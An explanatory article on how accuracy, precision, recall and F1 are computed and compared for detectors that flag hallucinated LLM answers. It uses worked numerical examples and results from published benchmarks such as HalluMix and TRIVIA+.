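# Accuracy, Precision and Recall in Automated Hallucination Detection

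## What a hallucination detector decides and how its errors are counted

A hallucination detector checks text written by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and flags statements that the model's sources do not support. Companies attach detectors to customer-service assistants, document summarisers and search tools. Many of these products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages relevant to the user's question and the model writes an answer from them. Retrieval makes hallucinations less common but does not eliminate them. In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), human annotators found at least one hallucination in 43.1% of 17,790 RAG answers written by six language models from 2023.

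A detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a sound answer that it flags, and a miss is a hallucinated answer that it doesn't. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 summarize these errors in different ways. What the figures mean depends on choices made before counting the errors, starting with how to define a hallucination.

### Groundedness and truth

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a company's free trial policy. According to the source passage, the trial lasts 14 days and eligible users can extend it once, by seven days. Only new users who have verified their identity are eligible. An AI assistant answers that the trial lasts 14 days and includes priority email support. The first claim matches the source. The source doesn't mention email support, so the second claim is a hallucination even if the company offers it.

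A hallucination detector decides whether an answer is grounded, meaning that the supplied sources support every statement in it. Under the test in *FactCG* (2025), a single claim is grounded if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true "according to" the document. A claim can fail by contradicting the source or by having no basis in it, and both kinds of failure count as hallucinations. The assistant in the example also tells the user that verification is not required, which contradicts the source.

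A statement can be true and still fail a groundedness check. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, a blog post from a company that sells detection software, gives an example in which the source is a short passage on the film *Boyhood* that names no director or writer. The summary adds that Richard Linklater directed the film and wrote it with Vanessa Taylor. Linklater did direct *Boyhood*, but Taylor did not co-write it. A groundedness check rejects both additions, while a fact-checker would reject only the second. Niu and colleagues applied the same strict rule when they labelled their data. If a model wrote that a restaurant takes credit cards and the source did not mention payment, the annotators marked a hallucination, with an extra tag for statements that might be true. Their reason was that models often get such details wrong, partly because what they learned in training goes out of date.

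*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares the two standards. Under the groundedness standard, an answer is hallucinated if the reference fails to support at least one of its claims. Under the factual standard, it is hallucinated if the reference contradicts a claim, or if a claim is checkable and false. An answer that adds a true detail from outside the reference therefore gets opposite labels. When a groundedness classifier (a detector that checks against supplied sources) is scored on factual labels, this mismatch in definitions produces false alarms.

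Groundedness also leaves out much that users care about. An answer can pass even if it omits half of what the user needed. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) and *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) both instruct their LLM judges that incomplete answers are acceptable. An answer that faithfully repeats a mistake in the source also passes.

### How detectors reach a verdict

The simplest detectors measure how closely an answer resembles its source. *Detect hallucinations for RAG-based systems*, a tutorial from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes one version that calculates the share of the answer's words that don't occur in the source. Another version turns both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that encode meaning, and subtracts their similarity from one. A wrong date in an otherwise copied sentence barely changes either score.

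Self-consistency methods need no source. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) had a model answer the same request twenty more times and measured how far each sentence of the original answer agreed with the new ones, on the theory that a model's answers are consistent about facts it has learned and vary when it makes things up. In one variant, an LLM decides whether each new answer supports the sentence, scoring 0 for yes and 1 for no, and the average is the sentence's hallucination score. The method targets factual truth rather than groundedness, and it misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

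Trained classifiers are usually much smaller networks that learn from labelled examples. Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model* (HHEM) takes a source and a text and outputs a number from 0 (hallucination) to 1 (consistent with the source). *MiniCheck* (2024) scores one sentence at a time against a document. For some of its training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which a fact follows only from two sentences together, then wrote versions with one of the two missing. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) gives each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer a probability of being hallucinated, and joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a highlighted span.

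An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model given a prompt that contains the source, the answer and instructions for deciding whether the source supports the answer. Some judges are told to return only a verdict, such as the pass or fail in *Reasoning's Razor*. The AWS judge is told to return a score between 0 and 1.

The last group splits the answer into separate claims before checking them. In the system that Yu and colleagues built, an LLM splits the answer, and a judge compares each claim first with overlapping chunks of the source and then with the whole source. The second comparison matters when the evidence is scattered. In the worked example, the assistant's claim that verified new users can extend the trial once, by seven days, rests on three sentences, and no single chunk contains all three. Splitting takes more computation because each claim needs its own check, and the sentences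 in the *MiniCheck* tests typically broke into two to four facts.

### Answers, claims and spans

The full answer in the free-trial example contains five claims. Two contradict the source, one has no basis in it and two are supported by it. Counting by whole answer gives one hallucinated item, while counting by claim gives three out of five.

Answer-level labels often come from labels on smaller parts of the answer. For the benchmark in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled each sentence, and the whole answer took the strictest of those labels. One hallucinated sentence in twenty is enough for the answer to be classed as hallucinated, so long answers have more chances to be classed that way.

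Span-level scoring also measures how precisely a detector locates an error. Yu and colleagues, following *RAGTruth*, count the characters highlighted by both the detector and the annotators. Suppose an annotator marks 30 characters and the detector highlights the whole 100-character sentence around them. The detector has found all the marked text, but 70% of what it highlighted is sound. Answer-level scoring would give it full credit. On the same test set, Kovács and Recski report an F1 of 79.22% for their larger model on whole answers and 58.93% on spans.

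### The four outcomes

In a hypothetical test, a detector checks 1,000 answers, 500 of which are hallucinated. It flags 400 of the hallucinated answers and 100 of the sound ones. Each answer therefore falls into one of four cells: 400 true positives, 100 false negatives, 100 false positives and 400 true negatives.

| | Hallucinated (500) | Sound (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (500) | 400 true positives (TP) | 100 false positives (FP) |
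| Not flagged (500) | 100 false negatives (FN) | 400 true negatives (TN) |

"Positive" refers to the class the detector is meant to find, here hallucinated answers, so a false positive is a false alarm and a false negative is a miss.

All the usual measures come from these four numbers. In this example most of them equal 80%, because the two classes are the same size and so are the two kinds of error. In the last column, the detector still catches 400 hallucinations but raises 200 false alarms instead of 100, so the measures differ.

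| Measure | What it gives | Formula | 100 false alarms | 200 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers classified correctly | (TP + TN) / all | 80% | 70% |
| Precision | Share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 66.7% |
| Recall | Share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of sound answers that the detector wrongly flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 40% |
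| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and specificity | ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 80% | 70% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 80% | 72.7% |

Specificity is the share of sound answers that the detector does not flag, which equals one minus the false-positive rate. Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight, however many answers each contains. That makes no difference here, but if only 50 of the 1,000 answers were hallucinated, a detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

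F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the smaller of the two. A detector with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of about 18%, although the ordinary average of the two is 55%. The F1 formula omits true negatives, so a detector gets no direct credit for sound answers it correctly leaves unflagged.

### Threshold and prevalence

Most detectors give each answer a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which an answer is flagged. If high scores mean hallucination, lowering the threshold flags more answers, which tends to catch more hallucinations and raise more false alarms. With HHEM, low scores mean hallucination, so the detector flags answers that score below the threshold. Vectara reports that an early open version of HHEM gave the *Boyhood* summary 0.9788 and that version 2.1 gave it 0.2576. At a threshold of 0.5, only version 2.1 would flag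 the summary.

A detector's operating point is its precision and recall at one threshold on one dataset. Researchers choose thresholds differently. *MiniCheck* mostly keeps the threshold at 0.5, to imitate a tool that works without adjustment, and notes that small changes have little effect because most checkers return scores near 0 or 1. For detectors that produce scores, Chen and colleagues picked the threshold with the highest F1. *FactCG* treats the threshold as something to adjust for each use, as several commercial products allow. An LLM judge that returns only yes or no has no threshold, so its developer would have to change the prompt or the model to change its operating point.

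Two further measures summarize performance across all thresholds. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate, and random scores give about 50%. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and its chance level equals the prevalence, the share of items that are hallucinated.

Prevalence is 50% in the worked example, by construction. In *RAGTruth* it was 29.1% for question answering and 68.6% for descriptions of businesses written from structured data. Recall uses only the hallucinated column of the four-cell table, and the false-positive rate uses only the sound column, so a change in prevalence alone doesn't affect either. Precision uses both columns, so it falls when hallucinations become rarer and everything else stays equal.

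### Which class is "positive"

Work on detection commonly treats "hallucinated" as the positive class. For example, *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) reports precision, recall and F1 for its "unfaithful" class. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of computer code with invented elements, starts instead with the share of correct code that a judge accepts and the share of hallucinated code that it rejects. Its appendix then treats the rejection rate as recall and the acceptance rate as specificity.

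Some work codes the classes the other way round. In both *MiniCheck* and *FactCG*, 1 stands for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one. If "supported" is the positive class, precision is the share of passed answers that are sound, and recall is the share of sound answers that pass. In the case with 200 false alarms, the detector passes 400 answers, 300 of them sound, so its precision is 75%, its recall 60% and its F1 66.7%. With "hallucinated" as the positive class, the same verdicts gave a precision of 66.7%, a recall of 80% and an F1 of 72.7%. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are 70% either way, so the choice of positive class doesn't affect the balanced accuracy in *MiniCheck*.

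The choice of positive class can change a published score considerably. Manakul and colleagues tested one variant of their method on sentences from biographies and similar articles written by GPT-3, labelled for factual truth. The same detector on the same sentences had an AUPRC of 93.42% when "non-factual" was the positive class and 67.09% when "factual" was. Chance-level AUPRC equals the positive class's share of the data, which was 72.96% for non-factual sentences and 27.04% for factual ones, so the lower score is further above chance.

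"Precision" and "recall" can also describe the model that wrote the answer rather than a detector. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), precision is the share of a model's claims that the supplied data support, and recall is the share of the relevant facts that the model mentions. A model that states only one supported fact has 100% precision by this definition.

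## Why one detector can lead overall and trail on precision and recall

A strict detector flags only the answers with the strongest signs of hallucination. It raises few false alarms but misses many hallucinations, so its precision tends to be high and its recall low. A lenient detector flags far more answers, which tends to raise recall and lower precision. A detector set between them can make fewer mistakes than either, and so have the best accuracy and F1, while the strict one has higher precision and the lenient one has higher recall.

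### One detector at four thresholds

The trade-off exists even within a single detector. Suppose a detector's scores for sound answers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for hallucinated answers follow the same curve, shifted up to a mean of 1.5. The curves overlap, so at any threshold the detector will miss some hallucinations and flag some sound answers. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 answers, 200 of them hallucinated.

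| Threshold | Hallucinations caught (of 200) | False alarms (of 800) | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 187 | 400 | 93.3% | 31.8% | 47.5% | 58.7% |
| 0.75 | 155 | 181 | 77.3% | 46.0% | 57.7% | 77.3% |
| 1.5 | 100 | 53 | 50.0% | 65.2% | 56.6% | 84.7% |
| 2.25 | 45 | 10 | 22.7% | 82.3% | 35.5% | 83.6% |

Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 1.5 removes 128 false alarms and loses 55 correct flags. That makes 73 fewer mistakes per thousand answers, so accuracy rises by 7.3 points, but F1 falls by about a point. Of the four thresholds, 0.75 gives the best F1 and 1.5 the best accuracy. On a finer scale, F1 peaks at a threshold of about 1.10 and accuracy at about 1.67. If two companies sold this detector under different names, one set to 1.10 and the other to 1.67, the first would have the higher F1 and the second the higher accuracy, even though both use the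 same model.

### The ROC and precision-recall curves

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. In the example, recall is 50% at a false-positive rate of 6.7%, and 93.3% at a false-positive rate of 50%. The area under the curve (AUROC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) gives a formula for the AUROC when the two groups' scores are normally distributed. It equals Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, evaluated at the gap between the means divided by the square root of the summed variances. In the example, this is Φ(1.5/√2), or about 85.6%.

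The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at the same thresholds. Its right-hand end is fixed, because when the detector flags everything, recall is 100% and precision equals the prevalence, here 20%.

Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall never falls. Precision usually falls, but it rises whenever the newly flagged answers contain a larger share of hallucinations than those already flagged. If five of a detector's ten highest-scoring answers are hallucinated, and eight of the next ten are, precision rises from 50% to 65% when the threshold is lowered to include the second ten. On a real test set the precision-recall curve is therefore often jagged, with a small rise at each hallucinated answer and a small drop at each sound one. In the bell-curve example precision falls at every step because the chance that an answer is hallucinated grows steadily with its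 score. Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, note that this condition is essentially the same as having a concave ROC curve, one that never bends upwards.

One curve dominates another if it is never lower and is somewhere higher. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that on a given dataset, one detector's ROC curve dominates another's if and only if its precision-recall curve does. Two detectors with the same recall on the same test set have caught the same number of hallucinations, so whichever raised fewer false alarms has both the lower false-positive rate and the higher precision. A dominating detector can match the other's recall at any setting with precision at least as high. Its best F1 is also at least as high, as Sumpter (2023) notes in *An interpretable alternative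 to the F1 measure*.

When the curves cross, neither detector is better everywhere, and one can have the higher AUROC while the other has the higher AUPRC. Davis and Goadrich constructed a case with 20 positive items and 2,000 negative ones. The first ranking had an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514. The second had a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPRC of only 0.038. The first ranking put more than half of the positive items near the very top. With 2,000 negatives, a false-positive rate of just 1% means 20 false alarms, as many as there are positive items, so small differences at the left edge of the ROC curve greatly affect precision.

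### Three detectors on the same thousand answers

Comparing detectors at one operating point each gives much less information than comparing their curves. Suppose three detectors check the same 1,000 answers, 500 of them hallucinated. Detector A has the results shown in the earlier four-cell table.

| Detector | Hallucinations caught (of 500) | False alarms (of 500) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
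|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 100 | 80.0% | 80.0% | **80.0%** | **80.0%** |
| B | 250 | 10 | **96.2%** | 50.0% | 65.8% | 74.0% |
| C | 475 | 300 | 61.3% | **95.0%** | 74.5% | 67.5% |

Detector A has the best F1 and accuracy but is second on both precision and recall, a pattern that also appears in published comparisons. B has the highest precision and is nearly always right when it flags an answer, but it misses half of the hallucinations. C has the highest recall, missing only 25 hallucinations, but it flags 60% of the sound answers.

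A's lead comes from more than falling between B and C. Choosing between B's and C's verdicts by coin toss for each answer would catch about 362 hallucinations and raise 155 false alarms on average. A catches more hallucinations and raises fewer false alarms.

Even so, the table doesn't establish that A is best at telling sound answers from hallucinated ones. Sameni shows that a single operating point only limits the AUROC to a range, from recall times specificity up to their sum minus that product. The range is 64% to 96% for A, 49% to 99% for B and 38% to 97% for C, so A's range lies entirely within the other two.

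B might well be the best of the three detectors, despite having the lowest F1 in the table. It catches 50% of hallucinations while flagging 2% of sound answers. If its scores for the two groups follow normal curves of equal spread, their means are about 2.05 standard deviations apart. With a lower threshold that produced 100 false alarms, the same number as A, B would then catch about 444 hallucinations to A's 400. With 300 false alarms, the same number as C, it would catch about 495 to C's 475. But real scores may not follow normal curves, and if B is an LLM judge that returns only a verdict, customers have no threshold to lower and can't reduce its misses this way.

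### Why it takes two rivals

The pattern has a strict limit. No single detector can beat the F1 leader on both precision and recall when all the figures come from the same test set. Writing P for precision and R for recall, as fractions, the definition of F1 amounts to

1/F1 = ½ (1/P + 1/R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it rises when both rise. Any rival that beat detector A on both would therefore have a higher F1 than A. If A has the highest F1 but trails on both precision and recall, different rivals must be ahead of it on each.

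By the same equation, a specialist with 95% recall and an F1 no higher than A's 80% can have a precision of at most 69.1%. The leader, A, must have at least 66.7% on both precision and recall, because an F1 of 80% requires that much on one even when the other is 100%.

Accuracy takes a little more work. Let q be the prevalence. The detector correctly flags a share qR of all answers. Since only a fraction P of its flags are correct, its flags make up qR/P of all answers, and the false alarms among them make up qR/P − qR. The sound answers that it leaves alone are the rest of the sound ones, 1 − q − qR/P + qR. Adding the correct flags to the sound answers left alone gives

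accuracy = 1 − q + qR(2 − 1/P)

For B this is 0.5 + 0.25 × (2 − 1.04), or 74%, as in the table.

The term in brackets is positive when precision is above 50%. Accuracy then rises with both precision and recall, as F1 does, so a rival with precision above 50% can't beat the most accurate detector on both.

The rule fails when precision is below 50%, because each extra flag is then more likely to be wrong than right. Take 1,000 answers with 200 hallucinations. Detector D flags 50 answers and is right about 15 of them, for a precision of 30%, a recall of 7.5% and an accuracy of 78%. Detector E flags 450 and is right about 180, for a precision of 40% and a recall of 90%. E is better on both measures, but its accuracy is only 71%. Neither matches the 80% accuracy of a detector that flags nothing. That baseline is the 1 − q in the formula, and a detector exceeds it only if more than half of its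 flags are correct.

### Why F1 and accuracy can pick different winners

Accuracy depends only on the total number of mistakes, while F1 also depends on how many hallucinations the detector catches. This is easiest to see when F1 is written in counts:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (all flags + all hallucinations)

*A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) gives an example with 1,000 items, 300 of them positive. One classifier finds 195 of the positives with 12 false alarms, and another finds 280 with 148 false alarms. Both have an F1 of 76.9%, but the first has an accuracy of 88.3% and the second 83.2%. If the second classifier found five more positives, its F1 would rise to 77.8%, higher than the first's, but its accuracy would still be more than four points lower. This is because the first classifier correctly labels 136 more negatives, which count towards accuracy but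 not F1.

Accuracy and F1 also imply different rules for when to flag an answer. Suppose an answer has probability p of being hallucinated. Flagging it improves accuracy on average if p is above one half. For F1, the extra flag adds 2p on average to the numerator and exactly 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises when p is more than half the current F1.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that when scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the maximum F1. Calibrated means that an answer with a score of 0.3, for example, has a 30% chance of being hallucinated. In the bell-curve example, the best F1 is 59.6%, at a threshold of 1.10, and an answer with exactly that score has a 29.8% chance of being hallucinated, half of the best F1. Accuracy peaks at a threshold of 1.67, where the chance is 50%.

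For calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. Since F1 can't exceed 100%, that threshold is never above 0.5, the threshold that maximizes accuracy. A developer who tunes for F1 will therefore flag at least as many outputs as one who tunes for accuracy. Neither threshold reflects how much a false alarm or a miss harms the people using the system.

Whether flagging an answer improves F1 therefore depends on the other answers in the batch. Lipton and colleagues consider an item with a 10% chance of being positive. If it is the most likely positive in its batch, flagging it raises the expected F1. In a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance, the best F1 is close to two thirds and the cut-off is about one third, so the item should not be flagged. They also warn of a "winner's curse", in which a threshold chosen on a limited sample may look best only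 by luck and do worse on new data. Davis and Goadrich recommend choosing thresholds on a separate tuning set for a similar reason.

### The shifting weights inside F1

Hand and Christen (2018), in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, object to F1 on more basic grounds. Their subject is software that decides whether two database records refer to the same person or thing, but the algebra applies to any detector. They rewrite F1 as an ordinary weighted average:

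F1 = wR + (1 − w)P, where w = all hallucinations / (all hallucinations + all flags)

The weight on recall varies between detectors because it depends on how many items each one flags. It is 50% for A, 65.8% for B and 39.2% for C. B flags few items and C flags many, so the larger weight falls on the weaker score of each, which is recall for B and precision for C. Hand and Christen compare this to measuring one person's height in centimetres and another's in inches. They argue that the relative importance of precision and recall should depend on the problem and the user, not on the detector under test.

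One defense of F1 is that it always gives more weight to the lower of precision and recall. This is arguably the purpose of the harmonic mean, since it stops a detector from getting a good score by sacrificing one measure for the other. Christen and colleagues trace this reasoning to C. J. van Rijsbergen's 1979 book on information retrieval, which assumed that users become less and less willing to give up precision for more recall. They answer that other averages, such as the geometric mean, also fit this assumption, so it doesn't single out F1. That seems right. It is reasonable to penalize detectors that do much better on one measure than the other, but the size of F1's penalty is a convention.

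The choice affects the A, B and C comparison only slightly if the operating points stay fixed. With equal weights on precision and recall, A scores 80.0%, C 78.1% and B 73.1%. A still leads, but its margin over C shrinks from 5.5 points to 1.9.

As a more thorough remedy, Hand and Christen propose adjusting the thresholds until every method flags the same number of items. A natural choice is the actual number of positives, which makes precision and recall equal. A already flags that number, 500 answers. If all three detectors had normally distributed scores of equal spread, B would move from last place to first at that setting, with 84.8% on both measures, while A would stay at 80.0% and C would fall to 75.7%.

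When Hand and Christen compared four matching methods on 1,295 records of scientific publications, the best method depended on the weight given to recall. One was best for weights below about 0.55, another for a short interval above that, and a third for slightly higher weights, while the fourth was never the best.

### The score for flagging everything

The flag-everything rule needs no model at all. Its recall is 100% and its precision equals the prevalence q, so

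F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

A rule that flags every answer has an F1 of 33.3% when 20% of answers contain hallucinations and 66.7% when 50% do. At 50% prevalence, detector B's F1 is 65.8%, slightly below the rule's, even though 96% of B's flags are correct. B's accuracy is 74%, compared with 50% for the rule.

The baseline of flagging everything matters most where hallucinations are common. At the prevalence Niu and colleagues reported for *RAGTruth*, it would earn an F1 of 45.1% on the question-answering part and 81.4% on the descriptions of businesses. An F1 of 80% would therefore be well above the baseline for question answering but slightly below it for the business descriptions.

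Lipton and colleagues showed that a detector with no information gets its highest F1 by flagging everything. If it flags a random share c of the answers, its recall is c and its precision is q, the share of answers that are hallucinated, which gives an F1 of 2qc/(q + c). F1 rises with c, so it is highest when the detector flags every answer. A developer who tunes a poor detector for F1 will therefore tend to end up with one that flags nearly everything.

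### When "supported" becomes the positive class

In studies that treat "supported" as the positive class, precision and recall describe the answers a detector passes. The table shows the figures for A, B and C recalculated this way from the same verdicts.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with "hallucinated" as positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| B | 66.2% | 98.0% | 79.0% | 65.8% |
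| C | 88.9% | 40.0% | 55.2% | 74.5% |

B and C have switched places on precision and recall. B now has the best recall because it passes 490 of the 500 sound answers, but it has the worst precision because it also passes 250 hallucinated ones. C now has the best precision because 200 of the 225 answers it passes are sound.

The specialists' F1 scores change by 13 and 19 points. B is now almost level with A, and C, which was comfortably ahead of B, is far behind. Readers therefore need to know which class counts as positive before they conclude anything about false alarms from a detector's "high precision".

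### Averages over several test sets

Comparisons often cover several test sets and rank detectors by their average score. The top-ranked detector may not have the best score on any single set. In this invented example, the cells give F1 scores, and the last column gives each detector's average rank across the sets.

| Detector | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Mean F1 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
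| X | 85% | 85% | 40% | 70.0% | 1.67 |
| Y | 60% | 60% | 85% | 68.3% | 2.33 |
| Z | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80.0% | 2.00 |

Z has the best mean and comes second on every set. X beats each rival on two of the three sets, which makes it a Condorcet winner in voting theory, and it has the best average rank. Colombo, Noiry and Irurozki (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, tested this kind of rank-based method on more than 270,000 real and synthetic scores for language software and reached different conclusions about the leading systems than plain averaging gives. They consider ranks more reliable. But ranks discard the size of the gaps, and X would be a poor choice for someone whose documents resemble set 3. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), a framework for benchmarks, lets users aggregate scores according to their own preferences.

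When results are averaged over several test sets, one detector can beat another on both mean precision and mean recall but have a lower mean F1, a result that is impossible on a single test set. Suppose detector A has 100% precision and 10% recall on one test set, and 10% precision and 100% recall on another. Its F1 is 18.2% on both, but its mean precision and mean recall are both 55%. Detector B, with 50% precision and 50% recall on each set, trails A on both of those averages but has a mean F1 of 50%.

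Averaging F1 also gives extra influence to test sets where hallucinations are rare, because flagging everything scores lower on them and leaves more room to improve. Lipton and colleagues give an example with two labels, with prevalences of 50% and 10%. Flagging everything gives F1 scores of 67% and 18%, an average of 42%. Detecting only the rare label perfectly would raise the average to 84%, compared with 59% for the common one. They saw this effect in software that assigned 26,853 subject labels to biomedical articles. When they set thresholds to maximize the average F1 over labels, the software applied several very rare labels, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents.

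Pooling all the answers into one large test set avoids averaging, but it creates a different problem when scores aren't on the same scale everywhere. Pic and colleagues give a theoretical example from weather forecasting in which forecast A was better than forecast B at both of two locations, at every threshold, but B's values were twice as spread out at one of the locations. When they pooled the results using two published methods, the curves crossed, which wrongly suggested that each forecast was better for some purposes. For the same reason, a detector whose scores run higher on long documents than on short ones could look worse in a pooled comparison even if it were better on each kind of document.

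## Comparisons of several detectors on the same test data

In published comparisons, the detector with the best F1 usually scores below the best on at least one other measure. Often this is either precision or recall. Less often it is both, as with detector A in the constructed example, and it can also be accuracy.

### A leader on accuracy and F1 but not on precision or recall

*HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) tests seven detectors on about 6,500 texts, half of them hallucinated. Quotient Detections had the best accuracy and F1 but came second on precision and third on recall.

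| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | **82.1%** | **84.0%** | 76.4% | 93.2% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 80.8% | 83.2% | 74.4% | 94.4% |
| Lynx 8B | 80.8% | 82.8% | 75.4% | 91.9% |
| Ragas Faithfulness | 78.7% | 81.8% | 71.9% | **95.0%** |
| Azure Groundedness | 78.4% | 78.8% | **78.1%** | 79.5% |
| Vertex AI Grounding | 72.7% | 77.2% | 66.8% | 91.5% |
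| HHEM-2.1-Open | 74.9% | 77.1% | 71.5% | 83.6% |

Quotient Detections is an LLM judge that checks an answer sentence by sentence. Its maker, Quotient AI, ran the comparison. Azure Groundedness and Vertex AI Grounding are commercial services from Microsoft and Google, and Lynx is a Llama model fine-tuned to detect hallucinations.

Ragas is an open-source tool that splits an answer into claims and reports the share that the source supports. Emery and colleagues flagged every answer in which Ragas found even one unsupported claim, which helps to explain the tool's high recall. Its figures imply that it caught about 60 more hallucinations than Quotient Detections and raised about 270 more false alarms.

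Azure's lead on precision is less secure because it is only 1.7 points and Azure returned no verdict on 304 of the longest examples, which tend to be harder. If Azure had flagged all 304 and half of those flags had been wrong, its precision would have dropped to about 75.6%, below Quotient's.

The ranking also depends on the mix of texts, which came from 18 existing datasets. Quotient Detections had the best accuracy on only three of them. On summaries of medical papers from PubMed, it scored 62.9%, while Lynx scored 91.1%. Both sentence-by-sentence detectors, Quotient Detections and MiniCheck, had a recall close to 100% on summaries because they flagged too many of them. Emery and colleagues suspect that a sentence is harder to verify without the sentences around it, for example because it is unclear what a pronoun refers to.

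### Leaders on F1 that also trail on accuracy

Chen and colleagues compared six detectors on TRIVIA+, their own benchmark, which has source texts of up to 94,000 characters. Three of the detectors were LLM judges built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The first used a hand-written prompt, the second added three examples that the judge had previously got wrong, and the third used a prompt from Anthropic's automatic prompt improver. Two were versions of SelfCheckGPT, which compared each answer with three newly generated answers. The sixth was Mistral 7B, a small open model that Chen and colleagues trained on labelled answers.

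The test set has 645 answers. The published percentages are consistent with 224 of them being hallucinated, which makes it possible to work out how many each detector caught.

| Detector | Hallucinations caught (of 224) | False alarms (of 421) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 184 | 122 | 60.1% | 82.1% | **69.4%** | 74.9% |
| Judge with three examples | 190 | 135 | 58.5% | **84.8%** | 69.2% | 73.8% |
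| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 163 | 96 | **62.9%** | 72.8% | 67.5% | **75.7%** |
| Judge with improved prompt | 185 | 143 | 56.4% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Trained Mistral 7B | 173 | 125 | 58.1% | 77.2% | 66.3% | 72.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 187 | 198 | 48.6% | 83.5% | 61.4% | 63.6% |

The plain judge has the best F1 but trails on the other three measures. Compared with SelfCheckGPT using Claude, it caught 21 more hallucinations but raised 26 more false alarms, so it made five more mistakes overall and its accuracy is lower. About 45% of its 47 additional flags were correct, which is below the 50% needed to improve accuracy but above the roughly 34% (half of SelfCheckGPT's F1) needed to improve F1.

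The judge has the best F1, followed by the same model with three examples in its prompt, which has the best recall. Adding the examples caught six more hallucinations but produced 13 more false alarms. Differences this small may not appear on other data. With 645 answers, the 95% margin of error on a single accuracy figure is about ±3.3 points, while the gap between the judge and SelfCheckGPT is 0.8 points.

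The judge's lead on F1 comes from the long documents. For sources shorter than 1,000 characters, SelfCheckGPT with Claude had an F1 of 73.9%, compared with 71.2% for the judge. For sources longer than 5,000 characters, the judge had an F1 of 62.1%, compared with 50.8% for SelfCheckGPT.

Chen and colleagues conclude that long documents make all the detectors worse, but some of the fall in F1 occurs because fewer of the answers from long documents are hallucinated. Across all of TRIVIA+, 40.0% of answers from short sources are hallucinated, compared with 27.8% from long ones. If the judge's recall and false-positive rate were the same at every length, the lower prevalence would still reduce its F1 by about nine points, which is the entire drop observed. For SelfCheckGPT, the same calculation predicts a fall of about eight points, far less than the actual fall of 23.

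On Dolly, a smaller benchmark with answers from seven models, the judge and SelfCheckGPT swap places.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.7% | 81.0% | **66.7%** | 65.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 54.7% | **84.5%** | 66.4% | 61.9% |
| LLM judge | **64.6%** | 65.5% | 65.1% | **69.7%** |
| Judge with three examples | 56.9% | 74.8% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
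| Judge with improved prompt | 54.6% | 78.8% | 64.5% | 62.7% |

SelfCheckGPT with Claude now has the best F1, and the plain judge has the best precision and accuracy. F1 varies by only 2.2 points across the detectors, but precision varies by 10 and recall by 19, so comparing only F1 misses most of the difference between them.

A third example comes from the 210 task-oriented conversations in DiaHalu, a benchmark that also counts incoherent and irrelevant replies as hallucinations. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested TeQHallu, a method in which a language model turns the reference text into a database and queries it to check the answer. With GPT-4 as the model, TeQHallu had the best F1, 58.2%, with a precision of 53.3% and a recall of 64.0%. With ordinary prompts, GPT-4 had a higher precision,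 74.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a higher recall, 97.3%.

Vukovic and colleagues don't report accuracy for these conversations, but their percentages are consistent with 75 of the 210 being hallucinated. On that basis, accuracy was 67.1% for TeQHallu with GPT-4 and 73.3% for GPT-4 prompted to reason step by step, although the latter's F1 was only 51.7%.

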